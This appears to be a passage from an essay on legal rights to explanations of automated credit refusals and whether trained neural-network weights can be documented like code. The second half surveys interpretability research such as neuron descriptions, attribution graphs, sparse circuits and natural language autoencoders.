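American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to entitle refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and explicitly bars them from saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

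The first letter does little more than this, so it would fail. The second would pass, although it is the shortest of the three. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. They must name the factors the system actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see what a factor has to do with repayment. The commentary's example is the age of a car. An American applicant may therefore receive an accurate explanation and still be unable to tell whether the decision was justified.

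Even a short list of factors can depend on the lender's choice of comparison. The commentary allows the lender to find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. Like the choice of a baseline in SHAP, this choice can determine whether the refused applicant's income counts as a reason.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing people. In a second circular in 2023, the Bureau added that a lender may not pick the nearest reason from the agency's sample form if that reason does not reflect the real one. These circulars only interpret the law, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so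 a lender should check a circular's current status before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation and does not depend on the circulars.

### Which letter satisfies which rule

The table applies the four rules to the three letters, and to a version of the second letter that also says what changes in income or debt would have led to approval. The Article 86 entries assume that the right is in force and covers the loan. Most entries are judgements about how a court would probably read the texts.

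| Letter | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Main factor | Probably not | Probably not | Only if it also describes the network's role | Yes |
| Main factor and the changes that would have led to approval | Probably | Only if it also covers the logic and risks of the processing | Only if it also describes the network's role | Yes |
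| Justification | Only if it also describes the rule the lender applied | Only if it also covers the logic and risks of the processing | Only if it also describes the network's role | Only if it also names debt as the main reason |

None of the four rules expressly asks for the evidence in the third letter, that 150 of 200 similar borrowers defaulted.

### Whether the right should include a justification

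Górski argues that the European right to an explanation, properly interpreted, already includes a legal justification. Górski opposes several narrower readings, the narrowest of which the CJEU has since rejected by recognising "a genuine right to an explanation". Under that reading, the GDPR gives people only a limited right to be informed, because the word "explanation" appears in its introductory recitals and not in its articles.

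Courts in Amsterdam and Austria took a second view, that a company must disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases. Górski objects that such averages can mislead, because income might have a weight of 50 percent in general while one person's refusal depended on their credit history. Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the CJEU, read the law more broadly in the SCHUFA case. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, he held that people should learn both the method and "the reasons for a certain result". In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC similarly expects insight into the main parameters, logic and factors behind a decision.

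Górski thinks that information about the model is not enough, even when it concerns the individual case. Engineers developed explanation software for their own needs, such as finding faults in a model, but consumers need something they can act on. When researchers showed lawyers texts in which software had highlighted the most influential passages, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. If the law required only such output, companies could comply without helping anybody, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". The lender should therefore have to show how the refusal follows from the facts and the applicable rules.

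Górski also finds support in existing law. The Consumer Credit Directive calls for an explanation of the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. Under guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, companies should explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. The Berlin data protection authority already requires a justification for automated decisions.

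This is a good argument against sending applicants raw formulas, and the CJEU reached the same conclusion. It is a less convincing argument that the right must include a legal justification. An applicant can act on the statement "An income above 40,000 would have been enough", even though it doesn't justify the decision. The CJEU thought such a statement might be sufficient. Citing the same guidelines, it also said that companies should find simple ways to explain the rationale behind a decision *or* the criteria they relied on, which suggests that criteria alone can be enough.

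Górski's reading is more attractive to people who want to contest a decision than to those who want to qualify next time. For example, an applicant who wants to argue that a student loan should not count like a car loan needs to know why the lender treats the two alike. But a lender has no general duty to lend, so its refusal, unlike a judge's decision, will often not follow from a legal rule. The lender would have to justify the refusal mostly by its own policy and loan records.

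One could also keep explanation and justification separate. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) treats "explainability" and "justificability" as two requirements of European law. This prevents a company from presenting one as the other. An American case shows that a court can accept a sentence as justified without a full explanation of the score the judge considered. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score although the company that made it kept the formula secret, partly because the judge had separate grounds for the sentence.

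Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation software, and would add a layer of logical rules written by experts because such models can generate false claims. For example, a letter might tell the applicant that the lender refused them because their job was insecure. The applicant might well accept this as a good reason, but the lender's network has no input for job security. The letter would therefore violate both the European requirement to explain the procedure actually applied and the American requirement to name factors that the system actually scored.

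## What a code comment says, and whether weights can have one

A lender that kept the real reasons for a rule next to the rule would be less likely to send letters with invented ones. Programmers record their reasons in comments, notes beside the code that other people read and the computer ignores. Whether a lender can do the same for its network depends on which part of the software it wants to comment.

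One part is the program. In the programming language Python, the lines that calculate a score might look like this:

```
def score(x, W1, b1, w, c):
    h = maximum(0, W1 @ x + b1)   # one layer of ReLU units
    return w @ h + c              # combine the units into a score
```

Everything after a # is a comment, and @ multiplies lists or tables of numbers. People write and comment both this program and the longer one that trains the network, as they do with any other software.

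The other part is a file of weights, which for the lender's network contains nine numbers:

1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 2, −3, −1

The second lender, whose network counts extra debt only above 18,000, could use the same program with the same comments. Only the sixth number in its file differs, −1.8 instead of −1. Comments on the program therefore cannot explain why one lender refuses an applicant whom the other approves. The decisions differ because of the weights, which nobody wrote line by line.

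### Three kinds of comment

To try out comments on the weights, we can copy the numbers into the code:

```
def score(x1, x2):
    h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
    h2 = max(0, x2 - 1)
    return 2*h1 - 3*h2 - 1
```

A programmer can comment on what a line does, why it is there, or what the rest of the program can rely on it to do.

The comment "Extra penalty once debt passes 1" accurately describes what the code does, but it only restates the third and fourth lines. O'Reilly's *What Goes Inside Our Comments?* advises against such comments because the code is the definitive account of how it works. Coding Horror's *Code Tells You How, Comments Tell You Why* recommends first making the code easier to read. If a programmer renamed x2 "debt", hardly anyone would need the comment.

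The newsletter Computer Things defends some comments of this kind. Working software fills up with checks, logs and special cases until readers can no longer see the main idea, and a short comment giving an idealised version of the code saves them from having to work it out. The case for such comments seems even stronger for large networks. The most useful comment on the 160-unit network that learned from FICO's credit records might be "almost the same as one weighted sum". But these comments can go out of date, and retraining a network can change every weight at once.

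The comment "Because customers above 1 default more often" is meant to explain why the penalty is there. This empirical claim may be false, and even if it is true, it does not justify the line. The network already deducts two points for each 10,000 of debt through h1, as long as income exceeds debt. If that were the right deduction at every level of debt, customers with large debts would still default more often, but h2 would be unnecessary. The comment should be that each extra 10,000 of debt adds more risk above 10,000 than below it.

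The lender can check this corrected claim against its loan records, just as it can compare its formula with the second lender's. For an income of 20,000 and a debt of 15,000, the network gives an 18 percent chance of repayment, but without the extra penalty it would give 50 percent. If about half of the past borrowers with these figures repaid, both the comment and the weight are wrong about them.

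The comment "Score never rises with debt" is a promise about how the network behaves. *Comments Should Describe Things that Aren't Obvious from the Code*, a chapter of a book on software design, recommends comments like this because they let people use software without reading its code. The staff who write the lender's website could tell customers that paying off debt will never lower their score, without knowing anything else about the network.

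The promise holds on every branch of the network, and one can check this without listing them. The check multiplies each unit's weight on debt by its weight in the score, which gives −1·2 = −2 for h1 and 1·(−3) = −3 for h2. An active unit adds its product to the effect of debt and an inactive unit adds nothing, so if no product is positive, more debt can never raise the score. For a network with one layer of units, this takes one multiplication per unit. The promise can still hold for a network that fails this check, because a unit with a small positive product may be active only when a unit with a large negative product is also active.

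The lender should repeat the check whenever it retrains the model. Suppose that, among new borrowers with incomes above their debts, risk rises more slowly with debt above 10,000 than below. Training might then change the −3 to +1. For these borrowers, the score would still fall as debt rises, by one point per 10,000, so tests on typical customers would find nothing wrong. But someone with an income of 10,000 and a debt of 40,000 would have h1 = 0, h2 = 3 and a score of 2, and the lender would approve the loan. The lender could see the problem immediately from the product for h2, which is now +1.

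A promise usually has conditions, such as "x1 and x2 must be in tens of thousands". An applicant with an income of 15,000 and a debt of 8,000 scores 0.4 and gets the loan. If a programmer passes the full amounts to the network by mistake, the score is −9,998. Nobody could work out the correct units from the nine weights. Henney's *Comment Only What The Code Cannot Say* recommends comments for this sort of gap, after the programmer has expressed as much as possible through names and structure. Here somebody chose the units, and that person can write the comment.

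### What programmers know about their programs

Comments on why a line is there may leave out the most important reasons, even when people wrote the code. Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) gives the classic argument for this. It describes a group A that wrote a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a particular computer, and a group B that had to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, it still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, even though the documentation discussed at length the features that made them unnecessary. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help, and after about ten years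 their additions had made the original structure useless.

Naur concluded that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that someone with a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with the theory of a program can explain how it relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how best to change it. Naur called a program dead once the team with its theory had broken up, even if it still produced useful results. He thought it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone.

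The compiler case supports only the weaker conclusion that good documentation failed capable readers, and leaves open whether other documentation could have succeeded. Naur's general argument is that applying a theory depends on recognising similarities, which people cannot reduce to criteria, just as they cannot reduce the similarities between faces. This now looks less convincing, since networks recognise faces by arithmetic that people can write down, although nobody could follow it as a set of criteria.

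Programmers who let AI systems write code have revived the question. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) takes Naur to imply that the human programmer still has to build the theory, because the AI model cannot learn it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues instead that because coding agents remember nothing from one session to the next, the theory has to exist outside the agents, mainly in the code, where people can also inspect and run it.

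Neither answer helps with the lender's weights, because nobody ever had a theory of the −3 to keep in mind or write down. In Naur's terms, the weights were dead from the start. This matters when the lender has to change them, for example because a new law forbids lenders from counting hospital bills as debt. A programmer who had chosen the 10,000 could say whether the reason for it still applied, but the lender can only retrain the network on corrected records. Retraining takes very little time with nine weights, and it resembles Naur's advice to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh.

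### The argument that weights have no author

These difficulties suggest an argument that nobody can write a true comment on why a weight has its value:

(1) A comment on why a part is there reports the reason its author had for it.

(2) Nobody had a reason for giving each weight its value.

Therefore there is no reason for such a comment to report.

Premise (2) is nearly true. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) begins by remarking that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". But developers can restrict the weights during training. If the lender's developers had allowed only weights that keep the score from rising with debt, they could truthfully comment "negative because more debt should never help". That comment would explain the minus sign but not the 3. Managers may also have reviewed the finished network and decided to use it, which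 gives them a reason for the network as a whole but not for each number in it.

Premise (1) is weaker. Suppose a programmer inherits an old program with an unexplained two-second pause before printing. She removes the pause and finds that the printer loses the first page. She then restores the pause and adds the comment "gives the printer time to wake up". The comment is true even if the original author typed the pause by accident.

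The programmer arguably became a kind of author when she decided to keep the pause, and the lender's staff can do the same with the −3 penalty. They can set it to 0, find that the network now approves many people who defaulted, and restore it for that reason. They can then write a true comment on why they kept the penalty, though not on why training produced it.

### Functions without a designer

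Biologists regularly explain why a part is there without assuming that anybody designed it. For example, they say that the heart is there to pump blood. Godfrey-Smith (1993) writes in *Functions* that a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright changed the direction of the debate about such claims. Wright proposed, roughly, that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but animals do not have hearts because of the sound.

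*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) develops a historical account of this kind. Roughly, a thing can get its function in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things and exist because they had a certain effect, as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Or it may come from a device that has its own function and normally performs that function by producing such things. Either way, history determines the function, so a diseased heart still has the function of pumping even if it can no longer pump.

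*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to networks and holds that the function of a set of weights depends on how it helped reduce the loss during training. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likewise compares training to natural selection, because training strengthens patterns of weights that reduce error and weakens others, but describes training as a highly directed form of selection. The comparison is imperfect because natural selection works on many organisms that copy their parts, while the lender's learning algorithm adjusted a single network.

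Millikan's other route, through a device with its own function, seems to fit better. Engineers made the learning algorithm to reduce prediction error, which it does by producing weights. The weights could then have a function that derives from the engineers' purpose, although no engineer thought about the −3.

For the lender's network, one can state this history exactly. Call the weight on h2 in the score v. If training processes one record at a time with a step size of 0.1, then

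v = v0 + 0.1·Σ (y − p)·h2

Here v0 is the starting value, and the sum Σ has one term for each time the learning algorithm processed a record. In each term, y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if they defaulted, p is the chance of repayment the network computed at the time, and h2 is the borrower's value for the second unit. In the first example of training, one borrower's repayment moved this weight from −3 to about −2.91, so the record adds about 0.09. Records of people with debts below 10,000 add nothing.

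If v started at 0 and ended at −3, borrowers with larger debts must have defaulted more than the network predicted during training, counting those who owed the most more heavily. The lender could therefore write "negative because borrowers with debts above 1 defaulted more than predicted during training". This is a true comment on why the weight is there, though it does not report any author's reason.

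But the lender needs records of the training to write the comment about defaults. Millikan imagines an exact double of a person that forms by chance, and holds that the double's heart has no function because it has the wrong history. Similarly, if somebody drew nine random numbers and happened to get the lender's weights, every score would be the same, but the comment would be false.

The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function differently, as what it contributes to the system it belongs to. In this sense, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, although they have no purpose. The comment "Lowers the scores of people with high debts" describes the second unit's function in Cummins's sense, and it would also be true of the random copy.

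### What training selects for

A comment that states a function also has to identify the right effect. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that selection often doesn't settle which effect that is. If a toad's visual system helped its ancestors catch flies, and flies were the only small dark things around, evolution could equally well have selected the system for detecting flies or for detecting small dark things.

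The lender faces the same problem if every past borrower with a debt above 10,000 had also missed a payment elsewhere. Training would then have produced the same −3 whether debts or careless habits led to the defaults, so the comments "penalises high debt" and "penalises careless borrowers" fit the history equally well. The lender would do better to write about debt, which the network receives as input, and treat the cause of the defaults as a separate question about borrowers.

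The main stage of a language model's training compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next in a text, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains. It therefore rewards probable words, whether or not they make a true statement. The comment "This part recalls facts" might then credit training with the wrong aim, because training would have kept that part just as readily if most texts had repeated a mistake. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also doubts that this stage gives a model functions directed at things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more hopeful about models that developers train further on people's ratings of their answers.

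### Parts with no function, or several

The biological comparison also gives a reason to expect that some parts of a network have no function. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, warns against "just-so stories" about finished networks in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Some parts may be like the human tailbone, which has lost its original use, and others may be side effects of training that never had a use.

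Suppose the lender's network had a third unit, max(0, x2 − 40), with a weight of 5 in the score, and that no past borrower owed more than 400,000. The unit would have output zero for every record, so training would have left the 5 at its random starting value. An applicant with a debt of 410,000 would get five extra points because of it. The comment "Left over from the random start" would be true of this weight, and would probably be the most useful comment in the file.

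Even a part that seems to have an obvious job may be unnecessary. Networks that recognise images often contain units that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks while discouraging this specialisation. One network's accuracy rose by over 2 percent, and in another they could reduce specialisation by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. When they encouraged specialisation instead, accuracy fell in every network they tried. A comment such as "detects cats" could therefore be true of a unit without explaining how the network recognises cats.

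Several units can also perform one function together. The lender could replace the second unit with two identical copies and give them weights of −7 and +4. These add up to the original −3, so every score stays the same. But "rewards high debt" would now be an accurate comment on the copy with +4, and anyone who read only that comment would misunderstand the network. A better comment would describe both copies together.

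*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not assume there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and should judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. By this standard, the two copies count as one part if the lender wants to know how debt affects the score. But an engineer who is about to delete one of them needs a separate comment on each.

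### How to find a comment on weights false

A comment added to weights after training is a hypothesis, and it is worth little unless some result would count against it. Algebra can refute a comment on what a weight does, and one applicant is enough to disprove a promise about the model's decisions. Claims about why training produced a part of the model are harder to test. The most direct test is to change the training and see whether the part still appears.

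In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this with language models of 14 to 160 million weights. They studied induction heads, parts that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and then "A" again, an induction head raises the probability that "B" comes next. They estimated how much each training text had contributed to these heads, and found that texts with many repetitions, such as computer markup, contributed most. When they retrained the models without the most influential texts, at most 10 percent of the total, the induction heads appeared later or more weakly. Leaving out the same number of random texts made hardly any difference. Repeating the influential texts made the heads appear sooner.

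But by the end of training, the heads were about equally strong either way. The comment "Markup files made this part appear sooner" would therefore be true, but "This part is here because of the markup files" would be false if it means that the part would be missing without them.

Switching off part of a finished network is a weaker test of what that part does. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra points out that a model may get worse at French without a certain neuron just because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts, not because it is responsible for French. Saphra recommends also checking whether the part and the ability appear at the same time during training, and whether they occur together across many training runs.

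*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatically generated descriptions of what a language model's parts respond to often score about as well when the model's weights are random as when it is trained. A good score therefore does not show that training gave a part the function in its description.

The lender's network is small enough to retrain hundreds of times from different random starts. Suppose almost every run produces an extra penalty for high debt, and the penalty disappears when the lender leaves out the records of people with large debts. That supports the comment that those people's defaults produced the penalty. But if the penalty begins at 10,000 in some runs and at 18,000 in others, with about equal accuracy, then the comment "starts at 1 because risk increases there" is false. An honest comment would be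 "the records support an extra penalty, but not this exact starting point".

Even a comment that passes these tests may not justify the weight it explains. Suppose the lender had trained the network to reproduce its loan officers' past decisions, and the officers had been prejudiced against people with hospital debts. Retraining without those decisions might show that they caused the network's penalty for hospital debts. The comment "negative because our officers refused people with hospital debts" would then be true, but it would give the lender a good reason to stop using the network.

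## Attempts to annotate trained networks

The lender's network has nine weights, so one employee could comment on all of them in an afternoon. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion. Nobody can comment on that many by hand, so researchers have tried to get other language models to write the comments.

### One language model describes another

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A neuron here is a unit much like the lender's h1 and h2, and it outputs a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model reads. OpenAI gave GPT-4 some passages with a neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on text. The score measured how well the predictions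 matched the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI called most of those neurons "not very interesting". GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did, and the method worked poorly on larger models.

Even a perfect score would show only when a neuron is active, not what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might make the model capitalise the next word or help it count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that mentioned the concept in OpenAI's description and on no others, and whether it affected how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no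 causal effect.

Researchers have since changed how they score descriptions, what they describe and how they search for descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) credits Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI, with cutting the cost of scoring about 150-fold. Delphi uses free models and an easier test, in which the scoring model only has to pick out the passages that activate a neuron.

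Many researchers also stopped describing individual neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the neurons' activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much longer list. Many features respond to a single recognisable topic, which makes them easier to label. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) let an AI agent propose competing descriptions and write new prompts to test them. The agent's descriptions were better than those from a single attempt. This method is closer to how a programmer would check a comment, by looking for an input that makes it false.

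### Small networks that people can read almost in full

Researchers have learned much more about networks that do only one simple task. The best known example is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Researchers found that certain networks learn to do this with angles. The number 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180 degrees. Their sum, 420 degrees, is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

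*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this the Clock algorithm and shows that other networks learn a different one for the same task. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, or 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is again 2 o'clock.

The difference shows up in the scores that the networks give to each possible answer c. If a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores from one circle are proportional to

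Clock: cos(w·(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w·(a − b)/2)| · cos(w·(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer, but the Pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. This factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6. It is 0 for 10 and 4, because they are opposite each other and the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A Pizza network therefore has to combine several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by comparing the scores for pairs with the same sum.

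The algorithm a network learns depends on its width and the strength of its attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. Small changes in either can switch a network from one algorithm to the other. So the comment "adds the two angles" can be true of one network but false of another that gives the same answers.

A more general comment may cover both Clock and Pizza networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that if a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4, it must be 2. In one Pizza network, a neuron that was strongly active for a number was also active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Other groups of neurons had other spacings, and only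 the correct answer fitted all of them. This general description is compatible with the more specific ones, just as "sorts the list" is a true comment on many programs that sort in different ways.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turned small trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, into programs. The programs are written in RASP, a family of programming languages whose instructions resemble what a transformer does. The first step translates the whole network, and the translation is exact if simpler steps can replace some of the network's rescaling steps. Like the exact list of branches for a ReLU network, the resulting program is far too long to read, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

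The second step removes parts of the program and replaces tables of learned numbers with simple named operations. Huang and colleagues accept the shorter program if its output matches the network's on at least 90 percent of test inputs. For a network that finds the most common symbol in a list, the method recovered a program that counts the symbols and outputs the one with the highest count. It also recovered programs for copying a text and for keeping track of open brackets.

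The method often succeeded on networks that still gave correct answers on inputs longer than those in training, and it failed on networks that did not. This suggests that some failures occur because the network has no short program to recover, rather than because of the tools. Even when the method succeeds, a 90 percent standard allows the program to be wrong about one input in ten, so a lender could not send it to applicants as the rule behind their decisions.

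### Following one answer through a large model

For large models, researchers have mostly given up on describing the whole network and try to explain one answer at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model. The researchers trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features to imitate Claude's neurons. People label each feature by reading texts that activate it. For each prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, in which the points are active features and the arrows show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. Extra points represent what the replacement model fails to reproduce.

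In one example, Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both a two-step method and a shortcut.

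Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the comment "works out the state first", because the comment could be used to predict the effect of a change before the researchers made it.

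"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from these successes, and the paper says that even they show only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the Dallas graph does not show how Claude would answer a question about rivers.

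Another problem is that the graph describes the replacement model, not the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested replacement models of this kind on a toy logic network whose steps were known. The replacement models could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. This error would hide an intermediate step like Texas, so it casts more doubt on the graphs that show only shortcuts than on the Dallas graph. Researchers may not need a replacement model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's ordinary neurons can be as sparse a basis as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and traced circuits directly through them.

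### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also make a network easier to comment on before training it. The OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to be zero. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections for a person to follow.

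For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task. They replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough that someone could comment on every connection. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quoted text, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

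Another circuit counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary networks of similar ability. A comment that covers only one task is still useful if it reveals a fault nobody had noticed.

These sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues do not expect such networks to reach the level of the best models. They also tried connecting a sparse network to an existing ordinary one. When they changed the sparse network's signal from "double" to "single" and carried the change across to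 the ordinary one, the ordinary network became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments and found smaller circuits too, but doubted that they show what the full network does. Drori ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The resulting circuit had about 30 parts and was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts.

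A further test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to the second. The full network was also right on 81 percent of sentences with two men or two women, so it cannot have relied on the second method alone. Yet many of the circuits gave almost no probability to the right word on those sentences. A comment based on such a circuit would have described a rule that the network does not follow. Drori blames the method used to find the circuits and does not conclude that training with mostly zero weights is a mistake.

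### Comments on single weights

Sparse networks also let researchers test comments on individual weights, like the one on the lender's −3 in the previous section. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate conditions for when the weight matters. For one weight, the best condition was that the current word is "import" or "from", which Python programmers use to load other code.

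To test a condition, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the condition held. This had to restore at least 75 percent of what the model had lost, and switching the weight on only where the condition did not hold had to restore at most 25 percent. The condition also could not hold for more than half of the text, because the condition "always" would otherwise pass. They repeated the test on ten samples of text that the language model had not seen.

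In the two sparse networks, 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights had a description that reliably passed. In two ordinary networks, only 1.5 and 0.4 percent did. In the second of these, which has 70 million weights, 12 percent of the descriptions had seemed correct on the text that the language model used to write them. Without the test on new text, about 29 in 30 of those descriptions would have been unreliable.

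Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that these descriptions show when a weight matters, not what it computes. "Matters when debt is above 1" would correctly describe the lender's weight of −3, but also a weight of +3.

### Putting internal states into words

The newest methods skip the labels and produce sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted two copies of a language model for this. The first receives the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at one point in a text, and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. The measure of success is

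1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

so 0 means that the description was no help and 1 means a perfect copy. For three Claude models, the result was between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not by itself require readable English, so the researchers began by teaching the first copy to write summaries and then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

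In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a carrot. At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They rebuilt the numbers from both versions and added the difference between the two sets to the model's internal state. In about half the attempts, the model ended the rhyme differently, usually with "mouse" or "house".

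The method also produced a comment on why a behaviour was there. Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning the user's supposed native language, often before anything in the question hinted at it. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers. Retraining the model without these examples would be a stronger test, but finding the predicted fault in the data is good evidence.

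The descriptions also contain many false details. One wrongly described a text about Korean history as mentioning a particular chronicle. The researchers recommend relying on general themes, especially those that recur at several points in a text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that there is a more basic problem than false details. Rebuilding the numbers shows only that the description identifies the internal state, and a false description can do that. For example, "a careless borrower with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000" is enough to work out that the lender's two units both output 1. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the lender's network contains nothing about carelessness.

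Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. Deleting "careless" leaves the reconstruction unchanged, which shows that the word is unnecessary. When they tried this with real descriptions, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to settle whether any particular claim was true.

Later results support the objection. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained such describers for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. In the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions improved on every test. In the next 400, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematical problems and when a book was written. So a better reconstruction doesn't always mean a better explanation.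 Rewarding true claims near the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

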